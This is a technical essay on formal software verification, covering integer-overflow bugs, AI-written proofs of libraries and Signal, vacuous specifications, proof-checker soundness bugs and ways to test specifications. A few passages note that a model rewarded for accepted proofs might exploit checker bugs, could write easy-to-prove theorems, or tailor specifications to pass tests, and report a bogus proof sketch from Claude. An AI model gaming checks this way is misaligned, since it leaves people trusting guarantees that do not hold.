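Dafny accepts the search above, even though the same line crashes in Java. The reason is that Dafny's `int` is a mathematical integer with no upper limit, so `low + high` can't overflow. Bentley's proof had the same gap. To describe the Java program accurately, the programmer has to define a 32-bit type:

```dafny
newtype int32 = x: int | -0x8000_0000 <= x < 0x8000_0000
```

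When `low` and `high` have this type, Dafny adds a condition that their sum must also fit:

0 ≤ low ≤ high < n ≤ 2^31 − 1 ⟹ low + high ≤ 2^31 − 1

This time there is a counterexample. If `low` and `high` are both 1,073,741,824 (2^30), their sum is 2^31, which is one more than the maximum, so Dafny rejects the program. The programmer didn't need to suspect that line or allocate a four-gigabyte array to find the bug.

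The repaired line, `low + (high - low) / 2`, passes. Adding half the difference to `low` can't give a value above `high`, which already fits in the integer type. Unlike the range analysis, the proof can use the loop's condition, which guarantees that `low` is never greater than `high` inside the loop.

The programmer could also make the proof succeed without fixing the code, by adding a precondition that the array has at most 2^30 elements, so that the sum always fits. Every caller in verified code would then have to prove that its array is short enough, but an ordinary Java program could pass a longer array without any warning.

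Anyone who models an existing program has to make the same choice about integers. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 translate functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into the proof language Lean. CPython is written in C, where unsigned integers wrap around to zero when they get too big. Lean's ordinary integers have no limit, so the Lean version of one function uses special addition and subtraction that wrap around at 2^64.

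### Bounded checkers, automatic verifiers and proof assistants

Bounded model checking needs the least work from the programmer. The tool replaces a loop with a fixed number of copies of its body, turns the result into one large formula, and uses a solver to search for an input that breaks a rule. A binary search of up to ten elements takes at most four steps, so four copies are enough. The checker can then cover every sorted array of that size and every target, about 10^99 combinations for ten 32-bit elements.

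The result doesn't cover longer arrays. A bounded checker normally uses exact 32-bit arithmetic, so it could in principle find the overflow, and 31 loop steps are enough for any Java array. But programmers usually cap the array's length to keep the formula manageable, and with a cap of ten elements, or even ten million, the checker misses the bug.

Automatic verifiers such as Dafny, and Verus for the language Rust, have no such bound. The invariant covers any number of steps, but somebody has to write it. These tools also depend on how much the solver can handle. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* explains that such solvers accept only a simple logical language, which makes them predictable enough for Amazon's cloud service to run one a billion times a day to check access rules. Users also have to trust the solver, a large and complicated program.

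In proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq (formerly called Coq), users can state almost any mathematical claim and build the proof themselves, with some automatic help. This is the midpoint condition in Lean:

```lean
theorem midpoint_in_range (low high : Int) (h : low ≤ high) :
    low ≤ (low + high) / 2 ∧ (low + high) / 2 ≤ high := by
  omega
```

The first two lines are the claim, in which `∧` means "and". The last line calls `omega`, a procedure for simple arithmetic that produces a detailed proof. A small program called the kernel checks that proof. A bug in `omega` could make it fail to prove a true claim, but the kernel would still reject a bad proof of a false claim. If `low` and `high` were 32-bit numbers that wrap around, the theorem would be false, so no amount of computing power would produce a proof that a correct kernel accepts.

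A proof's trusted base is everything the proof assumes to be correct. For a theorem in Lean, this includes the kernel and the definitions used in its statement, but not the person, model or procedure that found the proof.

Some newer tools combine the two approaches. Slides from Lean (2026) list several that generate conditions from code automatically, as Dafny does, but leave the kernel to check the proofs. One of them, Aeneas, translates Rust into Lean. According to the same slides, however, this way of working hasn't scaled well in proof assistants so far.

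### Twenty person-years for 8,700 lines

Formally verifying real software used to take a huge amount of work. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about 23 lines of proof per line of code, and about 435 lines of code per person-year.

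*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes the C compiler CompCert as one of the first big successes of formal verification, because it showed that a realistic compiler could be proved correct. According to Dafny, CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler. Few companies could justify that much work on ordinary software.

Much of the work wasn't proving theorems. In an example from the Galois post, the author tried to prove a property of a function and found that it was false because of a data type chosen much earlier. The author then had to change the type, several definitions, and the proofs that used them. Most early AI provers could attempt only one theorem at a time, so they were little help with such changes.

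In 2025 the same author tried a general coding agent, Claude Code, on a research paper about programs that do several things at once. The agent wrote 2,535 lines of Lean and got about halfway through the plan. It could usually fix its own errors by reading Lean's messages. But it sometimes misunderstood a concept, wrote the misunderstanding into its comments, and later relied on those comments. These mistakes were rare, but they took so long to fix that the author thought using the agent had probably been slower than doing the work by hand.

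Models are well suited to writing proofs because, as Kleppmann argues, the checker will reject any nonsense they make up and they can try again. An invalid proof can get through only if the checker has a bug. Nobody needs to read the proof, so it can be long and ugly.

Models can now write proofs that they couldn't write in 2025. Aleph, a prover from the company Logical Intelligence, scored 99.4% on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems written in formal logic. But each problem comes with the statement to prove, so the score doesn't measure how well a model would write a program or its specification.

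### Turning 239 fuzz tests into theorems

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, used Claude to prove security properties for 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). All of the libraries were already on OSS-Fuzz.

The researchers took their specification from the existing fuzz tests. The fuzzers had been checking that the libraries didn't crash on the inputs they tried, and the researchers turned this into a claim about every possible input. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports 239 theorems, one for each harness. Each guarantees that for any input under 64 MB, the program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

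A proof covers every input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer that had run since the beginning of the universe would have tried a negligible share of them.

The theorems are about compiled machine code for RISC-V, a type of processor with a fairly simple instruction set. Working at this level removes the compiler from the trusted base, so a compiler bug like the ones Regehr found can't make the proof misleading. It also meant the researchers didn't have to rewrite the libraries in a language designed for verification. However, the proof has to deal with every instruction, so the researchers needed a formal model of what each one does. They also needed a model of how Linux responds to the program's system calls.

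Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. A binary with 18,000 instructions needed around 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines per instruction.

The work took a few weeks. At seL4's rate of 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, 180 million lines would take 18,000 person-years. That comparison overstates how much Claude did, because machine-written proofs can be much longer than necessary. Claude's theorems are also weaker than seL4's. Most of them show only that a library doesn't crash, while the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification says.

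### Bugs that the proofs exposed

If some input crashes a program, any attempt to prove that no input does so will fail. The prover then has to find out whether the proof needs a better argument or the code has a bug. Claude found hundreds of bugs this way that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes for them. OpenNET's examples include a flaw in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, that makes it write past the end of a buffer on certain inputs. Claude also found errors in the libraries' logic.

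This is strong evidence that proof attempts catch bugs that fuzzing misses, since these libraries had already been fuzzed with the same harnesses on OSS-Fuzz. But where Claude had to repair a library before it could finish the proof, the theorem applies only to the repaired version. The original version has no such guarantee and may contain the bug.

Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with the trusted components and the specifications for programs Claude couldn't prove. The 239 theorems are therefore a count of successes, not a success rate. An outsider can recheck the published proofs in Rocq without trusting Claude or Anthropic, then focus on reading the claims and the machine model.

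### What the 239 theorems leave out

The guarantee holds only within the model, which describes a program with a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and no libraries loaded at run time. OpenNET reports that multiple threads, libraries loaded at run time and hardware faults can still cause problems. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover bugs that depend on the timing of two threads, like the crash in the old version of Bun.

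A proof also covers only the code that its harness can reach. GStreamer's two fuzzers, for example, reached only about a fifth of its code, so a proof based on their harnesses would not cover the rest. If a harness calls a function in the wrong way, the theorem will be about that wrong call. This is a realistic worry, because Sheng and colleagues found dozens of defects in harnesses that were in use on OSS-Fuzz.

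The 64 MB limit is too small to expose some of the bugs in earlier sections. Suppose the researchers had applied the method to the faulty binary search, with the harness that turns bytes into a sorted array. A 64 MB input makes an array of about 16.8 million elements. The sum of its first and last indices never exceeds 34 million, so the faulty line works correctly, the theorem is true, and Claude could prove it with the bug still in place. The libxml2 overflow, which needs more than 2 gigabytes of input, would go undetected for the same reason.

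Most people also run these libraries on Intel, AMD or Arm processors, which use different machine code from the RISC-V code in the proofs. A bug in the C source that crashes the program on every processor should show up on RISC-V too. But a compiler can make a mistake for one kind of processor and not another, and some libraries contain separate hand-written code for each.

Researchers are starting to close that last gap. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof covering everything that a complete program for Intel and AMD processors does when it runs on Linux. Zellic and V12 believe it is the first such proof published. Those processors use the x86 instruction set, which is much harder to model than RISC-V. Experts guided the language models through the work, so it isn't yet fully automatic.

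### Signal's message encryption

Google DeepMind has used a similar approach to prove something more specific than the absence of crashes. Its system AlphaProof Code wrote proofs about the encryption in Signal, the messaging app. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes proofs that go down to the machine instructions for the 64-bit Arm processors in most phones.

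Two people who start a Signal conversation first agree on a secret key, and their phones then keep replacing it as they exchange messages. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) lists the properties the proofs address: attackers can't read or forge messages, an attacker who steals today's keys can't decrypt old messages, and the conversation becomes private again some time after a theft.

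None of these follows from the code alone, because every encryption scheme relies on some mathematical problem being hard. The main proofs assume that the basic building blocks, such as the encryption functions, are secure against ordinary computers. A separate proof shows that the first shared key stays secret from attackers with a future quantum computer. That proof is symbolic, which means it assumes encryption is perfect and nobody can decrypt anything without the key.

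As with the 123 libraries, the proof covers a small test program linked to the real code, in this case Signal's libsignal. It includes two-person conversations but not the whole library, and it leaves out key generation. An app could therefore satisfy every theorem and still fail to protect its users because its keys were predictable.

The agents took four weeks. Kohli and Chaudhuri put the proof at over three million lines of Lean, while EconoTimes, citing the accompanying paper, gives about 6.5 million. Lean's kernel checks the whole proof, but it can't check whether the 26,000 lines of trusted definitions describe Signal's security and the Arm processor correctly. People have to check those definitions by reading them. Reviewers often miss errors in much shorter patches, although experts who study a specification for weeks should do better.

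The team tested the definitions by putting two old bugs back into the program and obtaining proofs that each one broke a security theorem. The theorems therefore rule out at least some real mistakes, but two bugs are a small sample, and the team knew about both in advance.

Signal was also an unusually good candidate for formal verification because cryptographers have spent decades working out precise definitions of secrecy and forgery, which the researchers could build on. A company that sells train tickets has no comparable research to draw on when it specifies how refunds should work.

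### Proofs about a copy of the program

It is easier to write a second version of a program in a proof language and prove things about that version. Andrews and Zhang's project does this for CPython. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed review by a second agent, covering about 16% of the code that needs checking. The Lean version has 613,318 lines and nearly 19,000 theorems and lemmas (smaller results used to prove the theorems).

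Lean guarantees that those theorems are true of the copy, but not that the copy behaves like CPython. To check that, the researchers ran each copied function and the original on tens of thousands of inputs before attempting any proofs. The evidence that the theorems also hold for CPython is therefore only as strong as this differential testing, which would probably miss a difference that appears on one input in a million.

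Writing a copy can still be a very good way to find bugs, because it forces someone to decide what happens in every odd case. The project produced 418 bug reports. Most are minor, but about 55 of the bugs let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

### What carries over to AI-written code

People wrote most of the code in the 123 libraries, but the method applies to AI-written code too, because a theorem about machine instructions is true regardless of who wrote the source. If an AI agent writes a new image decoder in C and another agent proves that no image under 64 MB can crash it, nobody has to trust either agent on that point.

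For most AI-written code, though, the main problem is incorrect behavior rather than crashes. Most of the faulty patches that SWE-ABS classified had logic errors or were incomplete. The shop function that charges shipping on a $50 order never crashes, so a no-crash theorem would be true of it despite the bug. New programs also lack harnesses that other people have written and used for years. If the same agent writes the program and the specification, both can contain the same misreading of the request, and the proof will then confirm only that they agree.

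Using a published standard as the specification avoids some of this. In the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows the public document that defines the format. The theorem covers whether the output is correct, not just whether the code crashes, and its specification came from outside the model.

Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, in Rust, together with its proof. Verus confirmed that the interpreter follows a formal description of how Python behaves. The proof couldn't show that this description matches the real language, and Python has no official definition precise enough to use directly, so the researchers compared the interpreter with CPython on more than 1.7 million random programs. The two gave the same result on 99.95% of them. OpenNET attributes the remaining 0.05%, about 850 programs,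 to known edge cases.

New code has an advantage over old code because its author can write it to be easy to prove correct. Proof assistants work best on pure functions, which only calculate a result and don't read files or send messages. An agent can put as much of a program as possible into pure functions, prove those correct, and leave a thin layer of ordinary code around them. That layer still needs tests, because a bug there can pass wrong data to a correct function.

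At zkSecurity, a researcher has Claude Code write RISC-V instructions directly, without a higher-level programming language, and prove them correct in Lean, so there is no compiler to trust. The idea comes from a 2013 research paper, but writing the proofs by hand had seemed like too much work. The programs run inside a system that produces cryptographic evidence of a calculation. When one fails, the only clues are numbers that people can't interpret, so it is worth a lot of effort to get the programs right beforehand.

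Maintaining a proof should also take less expert work now, though there is less evidence for this. Any change to a verified program can break its proof, and repairing it used to take experts months more. An agent can now attempt the repair after every patch. Someone still has to decide what the new version should do, and whether a changed specification reflects a new requirement or just makes the proof easier.

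Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, report in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, as Kleppmann predicted, and to models of the program. They discuss a case in which Anthropic's Boris Cherny asked Opus 5.5 to formalize one of the company's own software packages and got 16 patches for bugs from a few short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real but point out that such a run doesn't establish that the package is now correct. For that, someone would have to define what correct means for the package and check that the formal version matches that definition.

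## How can formally verified code still be wrong?

A proof checker can't tell whether a specification describes what people want. If someone deletes the promise about negative results from the binary search's contract, Dafny accepts this program:

```dafny
method Search(a: array<int>, target: int) returns (r: int)
  requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < a.Length ==> a[i] <= a[j]
  ensures r >= 0 ==> r < a.Length && a[r] == target
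{
  return -1;
}
```

A function that always returns −1 never finds anything, but it satisfies the remaining guarantee, which applies only to results of 0 or more. The proof is valid, but the specification is vacuous, meaning so weak that wrong programs satisfy it.

Verified software can also fail because the proof leaves out part of the program, describes a different version of it, or relies on other software that has a bug.

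### Proofs that promise nothing about the answer

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured how much Dafny's approval means when a model writes the contract. Claude Opus 4.7 attempted each of HumanEval's 164 problems ten times, writing solutions in Dafny that a compiler turned into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, 3.4% had only other kinds of postcondition, and 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification.

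Without a postcondition, Dafny proves that a program finishes and stays within its arrays, but not that its answer is correct. The model was following the example in its prompt, which the researchers had copied from an earlier study. That example had no postcondition and listed expected outputs as tests, which Dafny checks only when the program runs. Most of the code was probably fine, but the evidence for that is that about 93% of the attempts passed HumanEval's tests, not the 99.1% figure.

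The paper illustrates the problem with a function that should return the largest number in a list. In one version, the specification defines the maximum correctly, but the function's contract never mentions that definition, so Dafny doesn't use it. In another, the contract uses a definition that is too weak. Written out in Dafny, the second version might look like this:

```dafny
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int) {
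  result >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
  return 0;
}
```

For the list [5, 3, 7], this returns 0, and Dafny accepts it because 0 is not negative. Someone who read only the method might trust the name `MaxCorrect` and not check its definition.

The researchers stress that a proof can fail their check without being empty. The check tests only whether a contract refers to a separate specification, so it rejects a good contract written directly in the method and accepts a useless one that refers to a named specification. The original binary search contract would fail, while `Max` passes. The 94.7% with no postcondition is therefore better evidence of a problem than the 1.9%.

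Passing the check doesn't guarantee correct code either. The researchers also built a system that discards any proof that fails the check and translates the verified code into Rust. On two sets of problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of its fully verified solutions still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications may explain many of these failures, but errors in the translation or the tests could explain others.

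On the second set, 1,316 solutions had a complete proof and also passed the hidden tests. Only 535 of these (41%) passed the benchmark's full set of checks, which cover the precondition and postcondition as well as the code. The rest presumably failed because of their preconditions or postconditions, since their code and proofs had already passed.

### Impossible assumptions and wrong formulas

A proof also guarantees nothing if its assumptions can never hold. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from FaithformBench, which tests how models translate mathematics into formal logic. One model received the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. But the model declared x to be a natural number in its Lean translation. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible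 assumption, so the false claim became provable.

The same thing can happen with a precondition. If the binary search required an array of negative length, Dafny would accept any code inside it. The mistake would show up as soon as other verified code called the function, because no caller could meet the requirement.

People write wrong specifications too. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) examines libcrux, an encryption library from the company Cryspen. One of its functions divides and rounds to the nearest whole number, which programmers do by adding half the divisor before dividing. The specification added 1,664, which is right for a neighbouring function that divides by 3,329, but this function divides by a power of two. With one setting, the specification turned 0 into 832, while the published encryption standard requires 0.

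The code that runs was correct but the specification was wrong, so any real attempt to prove that they matched would have failed. But the project's build settings made the proof tool accept that part without checking it. Symbolic Software also found a false lemma that 12-bit numbers, which go up to 4,095, fit in a single bit. The build skipped slow proofs by default, so the tool never checked the lemma, although the project's status page listed that file as fully verified.

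Symbolic Software sells security services and was in a public dispute with Cryspen, but it published the lines and settings so others could check them. Cryspen had written that nobody had found bugs in the verified code. Neither error contradicts that claim if "code" means the part that runs, but both show that a project can call something verified when no tool has checked the proof.

### Bugs around a verified compression library

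The lean-zip library is a better example of what proofs can and can't do, because its proofs were real and its bugs were elsewhere. Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, presented it in February 2026. He writes in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that Claude rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean with minimal human guidance. Claude then proved that decompressing compressed data always returns the original. His slides, *Lean* (2026), describe this result as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input", but the theorem covers only inputs under 1 gigabyte.

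This is the round-trip property that testers often use. By itself, it doesn't guarantee compression, because two functions that returned every file unchanged would also satisfy it. The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, not damaged or malicious ones.

The April 2026 blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, describes an attempt to break the library with Claude. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation, in case Claude gave up on code it knew was verified. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with AddressSanitizer and other memory checks. In 105.8 million runs, the fuzzers found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found two bugs in code the proofs didn't cover.

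One bug was in the ZIP archive parser, which no theorems covered. An archive records the size of each file inside it, and the parser tried to allocate that much memory without checking the number against the archive's actual size. A 156-byte archive with a recorded file size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) could crash the program.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime allocates 24 + n bytes. If n is 2^64 − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps round to 23. The program then reads data into a 23-byte space as if it were enormous, and overwrites the memory after it. This is the same kind of overflow as in the binary search. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 released by then, and no theorem about lean-zip could rule it out because those theorems assume that the runtime works.

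The lack of memory errors in the rest of the code is impressive, but the theorems may not be the main reason for it. Lean's design prevents most memory errors even in programs without proofs. Claude, which didn't know about the theorems, attributed the result to Lean's type system.

### Six CPU-years of testing CompCert

Stronger evidence comes from the C compiler CompCert. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes testing 11 compilers with random programs from Csmith and reports more than 325 bugs. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and compiled others incorrectly without warning.

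Six of the mistranslations in CompCert came from its unverified front end, the part that first reads the C code. One program checked whether −1 was less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but the compiled program returned false. CompCert had apparently treated −1 as an unsigned number, which turns it into the largest possible value.

Two other bugs came from CompCert's formal model of the processor. The compiler produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, which doesn't fit in the 16 bits available. The model left out that limit, so the proof allowed the instruction, but the assembler, which turns instructions into machine code, rejected it.

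All the other compilers had bugs in the middle stage, which optimizes the program. CompCert had proofs for this stage, and the researchers found none there after about six CPU-years of testing. This is stronger evidence for formal verification than the lean-zip result, because Csmith compares programs' answers and ten unverified compilers went through the same kind of test. After the bug reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proofs to more of the front end.

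### False theorems that Lean accepted

The proof checker is usually a small part of the trusted base, but it can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. It was false, but Lean's kernel accepted it because of a missing check. De Moura, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, explains that the proof also got past a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, by exploiting an unrelated bug.

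Lean's developers had fixed another kernel bug only days earlier. Patrick Hulin found it with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean release notes, 2026). In both cases, getting a false proof accepted required a specially written program that ran inside Lean and manipulated what the kernel received. Someone who makes an honest mistake in a proof is very unlikely to trigger such a bug, but a model rewarded for getting proofs accepted might. De Moura warned that "this is going to keep happening" because AI systems are good at exploiting these bugs (quoted in Brossard's security advisory, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, 2026).

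De Moura argues that independent checkers still work, since the false proof needed a separate bug in each. However, a third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because it copied the kernel's approach to that part of the language. Checkers that share code can make the same mistake, as can a program and a test based on the same misreading. Lean's notes on the second fix (2026) promise investment in more independent checkers and more testing.

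Users can also widen the trusted base by letting Lean run compiled code to settle a calculation. The kernel then doesn't have to check every step, but users have to trust the compiler. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a text function whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition. Given the same input, one returned an empty string and the other the whole text. That contradiction was enough for a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem.

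The mismatch wasn't a kernel bug, and Lean's developers fixed it within five days. Listing the theorem's assumptions in Lean would have shown an extra one for the compiled calculation. The list takes one command to produce, so it is worth checking before trusting someone else's proof.

### A correct design and a faulty program

The theorems in lean-zip are about the code that runs, but many other projects prove theorems about a simplified model of the program. Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, has reported what can go wrong when a proof covers only the model.

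Monad accepts transactions before it runs them, so its rules must ensure that each sender will still have enough money to pay the fee. In July 2025, the team spent four person-weeks proving that a Rocq model of the rules does this. The work was useful before anyone had written the code, because an early draft of the rules checked only the sender's balance. One person's transaction can also trigger spending from another person's account, which might leave that second person unable to pay the fee for their next transaction.

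Later, a computer on Monad's test network crashed because a transaction couldn't pay its fee. The model was right, but the C++ code had a bug. To save time, Monad runs transactions in parallel using balances that may be out of date, then reruns a transaction if a changed balance affects its result. Another feature had just changed how the code tracks which balances matter, and the new fee check didn't follow the new rules. The crash depended on timing, so the other computers on the network kept running.

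Category Labs fixed the bug before the public launch. It later proved that the C++ function matches the model, and says this second proof would have caught the bug.

In another part of Monad, a proof about the C++ code exposed an error that a more abstract model could easily leave out. A function read past the end of one array to reach the array next to it in memory. The bytes were where the programmer expected, but the C++ standard doesn't define such a read, so a compiler may assume that it never happens. Category Labs demonstrated the danger with a small program containing a similar mistake. Once compiled, it reported 123 for a memory location that held 0.

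The fee theorem also didn't rule out cancelling users' transactions unnecessarily, and an internal review found that Monad was doing this to some transactions. The theorem required only that accepted transactions could pay their fees, so a blockchain that accepted no transactions would satisfy it.

A formal model that an AI writes can be even further from the program. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which Claude had to model how Etcd, a database, keeps several servers in agreement. Claude more or less reproduced the standard description of the underlying algorithm from a research paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. In the same benchmark, nearly all the formal models written by the leading AIs had valid syntax, but they scored only about 46% for matching the real program.

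### The dispute over "formally verified"

Partly because of problems like these, *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) calls for abolishing the phrase "formally verified software". Keles would have people name the properties they proved, what they trusted and what they left unproved. For lean-zip, they would say that decompression reverses compression for inputs under 1 gigabyte, assuming that Lean and its runtime are correct. They would also say that the archive parser has no proofs.

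Keles is optimistic about proofs but thinks bug reports are easier for people to check. A person can usually reproduce the one case that a bug report describes. A proof is meant to show that nothing goes wrong in any case, but people still have to check its definitions and its model of the machine, and a mistake in either can undermine the whole proof.

When experts spent years verifying seL4 or CompCert, others could assume from their reputation that they hadn't proved something trivial, and reviewers and later users examined the work closely. Keles guesses that AI has since increased the amount of "formally verified" software about a thousandfold, far more than experts can examine that closely.

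A misleading proof can do more harm than a mistaken bug report because people may stop looking for bugs. Mistaken bug reports, such as false crashes from faulty fuzzing harnesses, usually just waste some time.

The lean-zip results led to a similar argument. Regehr (2026) wrote that the core problem with formal verification is working out what somebody proved and whether it relates to what you care about. Weissenbacher (2026) objected that the bugs were in the parser and the runtime, which nobody had verified. Both points are fair. The proofs did what they were supposed to do, but someone who heard only that lean-zip was verified wouldn't have known that a 156-byte file could crash it.

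Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, think the sceptics are partly right. They object to proofs about models that nobody has checked, against specifications that nobody has reviewed. They give the example of a queue that several threads use at once. Before proving anything, someone has to decide whether the theorem should cover memory errors, the order of items or both, and whether the program can run out of memory. A valid proof doesn't help if those choices are wrong.

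De Moura agrees that writing specifications becomes the central engineering task, but sees this as an advantage of formal verification. Attempting a proof forces people to state their assumptions, and a specification is usually easier to write than a fast program. De Moura also argues that a proof can't be gamed because it covers every input, but this holds only if the theorem is fixed in advance. If the model also writes the theorem, it can write one that is easy to prove, as `Max` shows.

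Other advocates want to shrink the trusted base. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* calls for machine-checked guarantees for every compiler and for tools that translate between programming languages. The Anthropic and Theorem proofs already avoid trusting a compiler by working on machine code. Keles welcomes that approach but thinks it solves only a small part of the problem, because people still have to trust the models of the processor and Linux. A verified compiler also wouldn't reveal a weak specification, since it would faithfully translate a search that always returns −1.

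### Testing the specification

Nobody can prove that a specification matches what people want, because what they want isn't written in logic. But programmers can test it. A simple way is to run the postcondition on results that they know to be right or wrong. Here are three possible results for a search for 3 in the array [1, 3, 5], checked against the shortened contract and the original one:

| Result | Correct? | Shortened contract | Original contract |
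|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| 0 | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| −1 | No | Accepts | Rejects |

The last row shows that the postcondition is missing a requirement. Vempaty and colleagues used a tool called Post2Exe to automate this kind of check. It turns a postcondition into a program and runs it on correct and incorrect outputs. The incorrect outputs are essential because a postcondition that accepted everything would pass any test that used only correct ones. But someone has to choose the incorrect outputs, so the method can still miss a requirement that nobody thought of.

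A related method is to prove small facts using only the specification. For instance, the original contract is enough to prove that a search for 3 in [1, 3, 5] returns 1, but the shortened one isn't, because it also allows −1. Microsoft Research's *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (2026) suggests writing such tests before starting on the main proofs. It warns that the tests can miss gaps and still need human review, and that an agent might tailor a specification to pass them, though the researchers hadn't seen this happen.

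Mutation testing works for specifications too. *Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems* (Ji, 2023) changes the code and looks for altered versions that still pass verification. For example, Dafny accepts the earlier binary search mutant with `low < high` under the shortened contract, which shows that the contract is too weak. Dafny rejects the mutant under the original contract, but a rejection is less informative because Dafny may just have failed to find a proof.

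Developers can also mutate the specification instead of the code. If the code satisfies a stricter version, the original may allow more than its author intended. *IronSpec* (2024) combines specification mutation with automatic sanity checks and small test proofs. It found ten specification bugs in six verified systems, with at least one in each.

A slow, simple program can sometimes serve as the specification. De Moura suggests that a person and an AI write an obviously correct program together, then the AI writes a fast version and proves the two equivalent. For binary search, the simple program would be linear search. This is like differential testing, except that a proof covers every array. But if the simple program is wrong, the fast one will be wrong in the same way.

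A specification can also help a model find bugs before anyone attempts a proof. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly missed the Monad fee bug when Category Labs asked it to review the code. When the team gave it a formal specification and asked for a proof sketch, it produced a bogus one. It found the bug only when the team asked for a counterexample. Category Labs now asks for counterexamples first, because its agents have sometimes spent days trying to prove false statements. This example covers only one model and one bug, but asking for a counterexample takes very little effort.

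People still have to read the specification. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the company Succinct used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to formalize 30 pages of new cryptography in Lean. Claude wrote the proofs with little help, and the work exposed an error in the cryptography paper. Most of the human effort went into reviewing the definitions and theorem statements, over dozens of rounds.

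Claude often swapped the order of "for every" and "there exists", which is easy to overlook and can change a statement's meaning. For example, "for every lock there is a key that opens it" allows each lock to have a different key, while "there is a key that opens every lock" means there is a master key. Claude also defined attackers who knew less than real ones would, so the security theorems were weaker than the paper's claims.

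The team found most of these problems only after having Claude build a document that showed each formal statement beside its English version. Dalal recommends building such a tool early, writing the definitions and theorem statements by hand, and using the model only for the proofs.

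## Which method catches errors that the others miss?

Detection rates from different studies are hard to compare because each study uses its own set of bugs. Researchers have to run two methods on the same programs to find out which errors one catches and the other misses.

### Reading code and running it

In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1985; journal version 1987), Basili and Selby had 74 people look for 34 faults in four small programs. The first 42 were students, who took part in 1982 and 1983. The other 32 were professionals from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation with an average of ten years' experience. At least 19 of the faults were the original programmers' own mistakes, and the researchers seeded some of the others.

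Each person used three techniques, each on a different program:

- Code readers had the program and its specification but couldn't run anything. They worked out what each small part did, combined those descriptions into one for the whole program, and compared it with the specification.
- Functional testers had the specification and could run the program. They chose typical inputs and inputs at the limits of the allowed range.
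- Structural testers wrote tests from the source code until every statement had run. Only then did they see the specification and check the outputs against it.

Among the professionals, reading found 1.24 more faults per program than the average of the two kinds of testing, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.73 to 1.75. Functional testing found 1.11 more than structural testing. Reading therefore found about 0.7 more faults per program than functional testing and about 1.8 more than structural testing. Reading also found more faults per hour, even though the professionals had mostly used functional testing before.

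The students' results were less clear. In one group, reading and functional testing did equally well, and structural testing found about one fewer fault per program. In the other group, the methods did not differ significantly.

The techniques also tended to find different faults. Readers found more interface faults, such as a function that receives the wrong argument, while functional testers found more control faults, such as a wrong condition in an `if` statement. Readers estimated most accurately how many faults they had found, and functional testers least accurately, which matters because a tester who overestimates may stop too early.

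This doesn't show that ordinary code review is better than testing. The readers had a written specification, programs small enough to read in full, and a procedure that required them to account for every part. A reviewer who looks over a patch between other tasks has none of these. The structural testers also had an easy target, since the two unit tests for the binary search run every line without exposing the overflow. On the other hand, the programs had no comments, which probably made reading harder.

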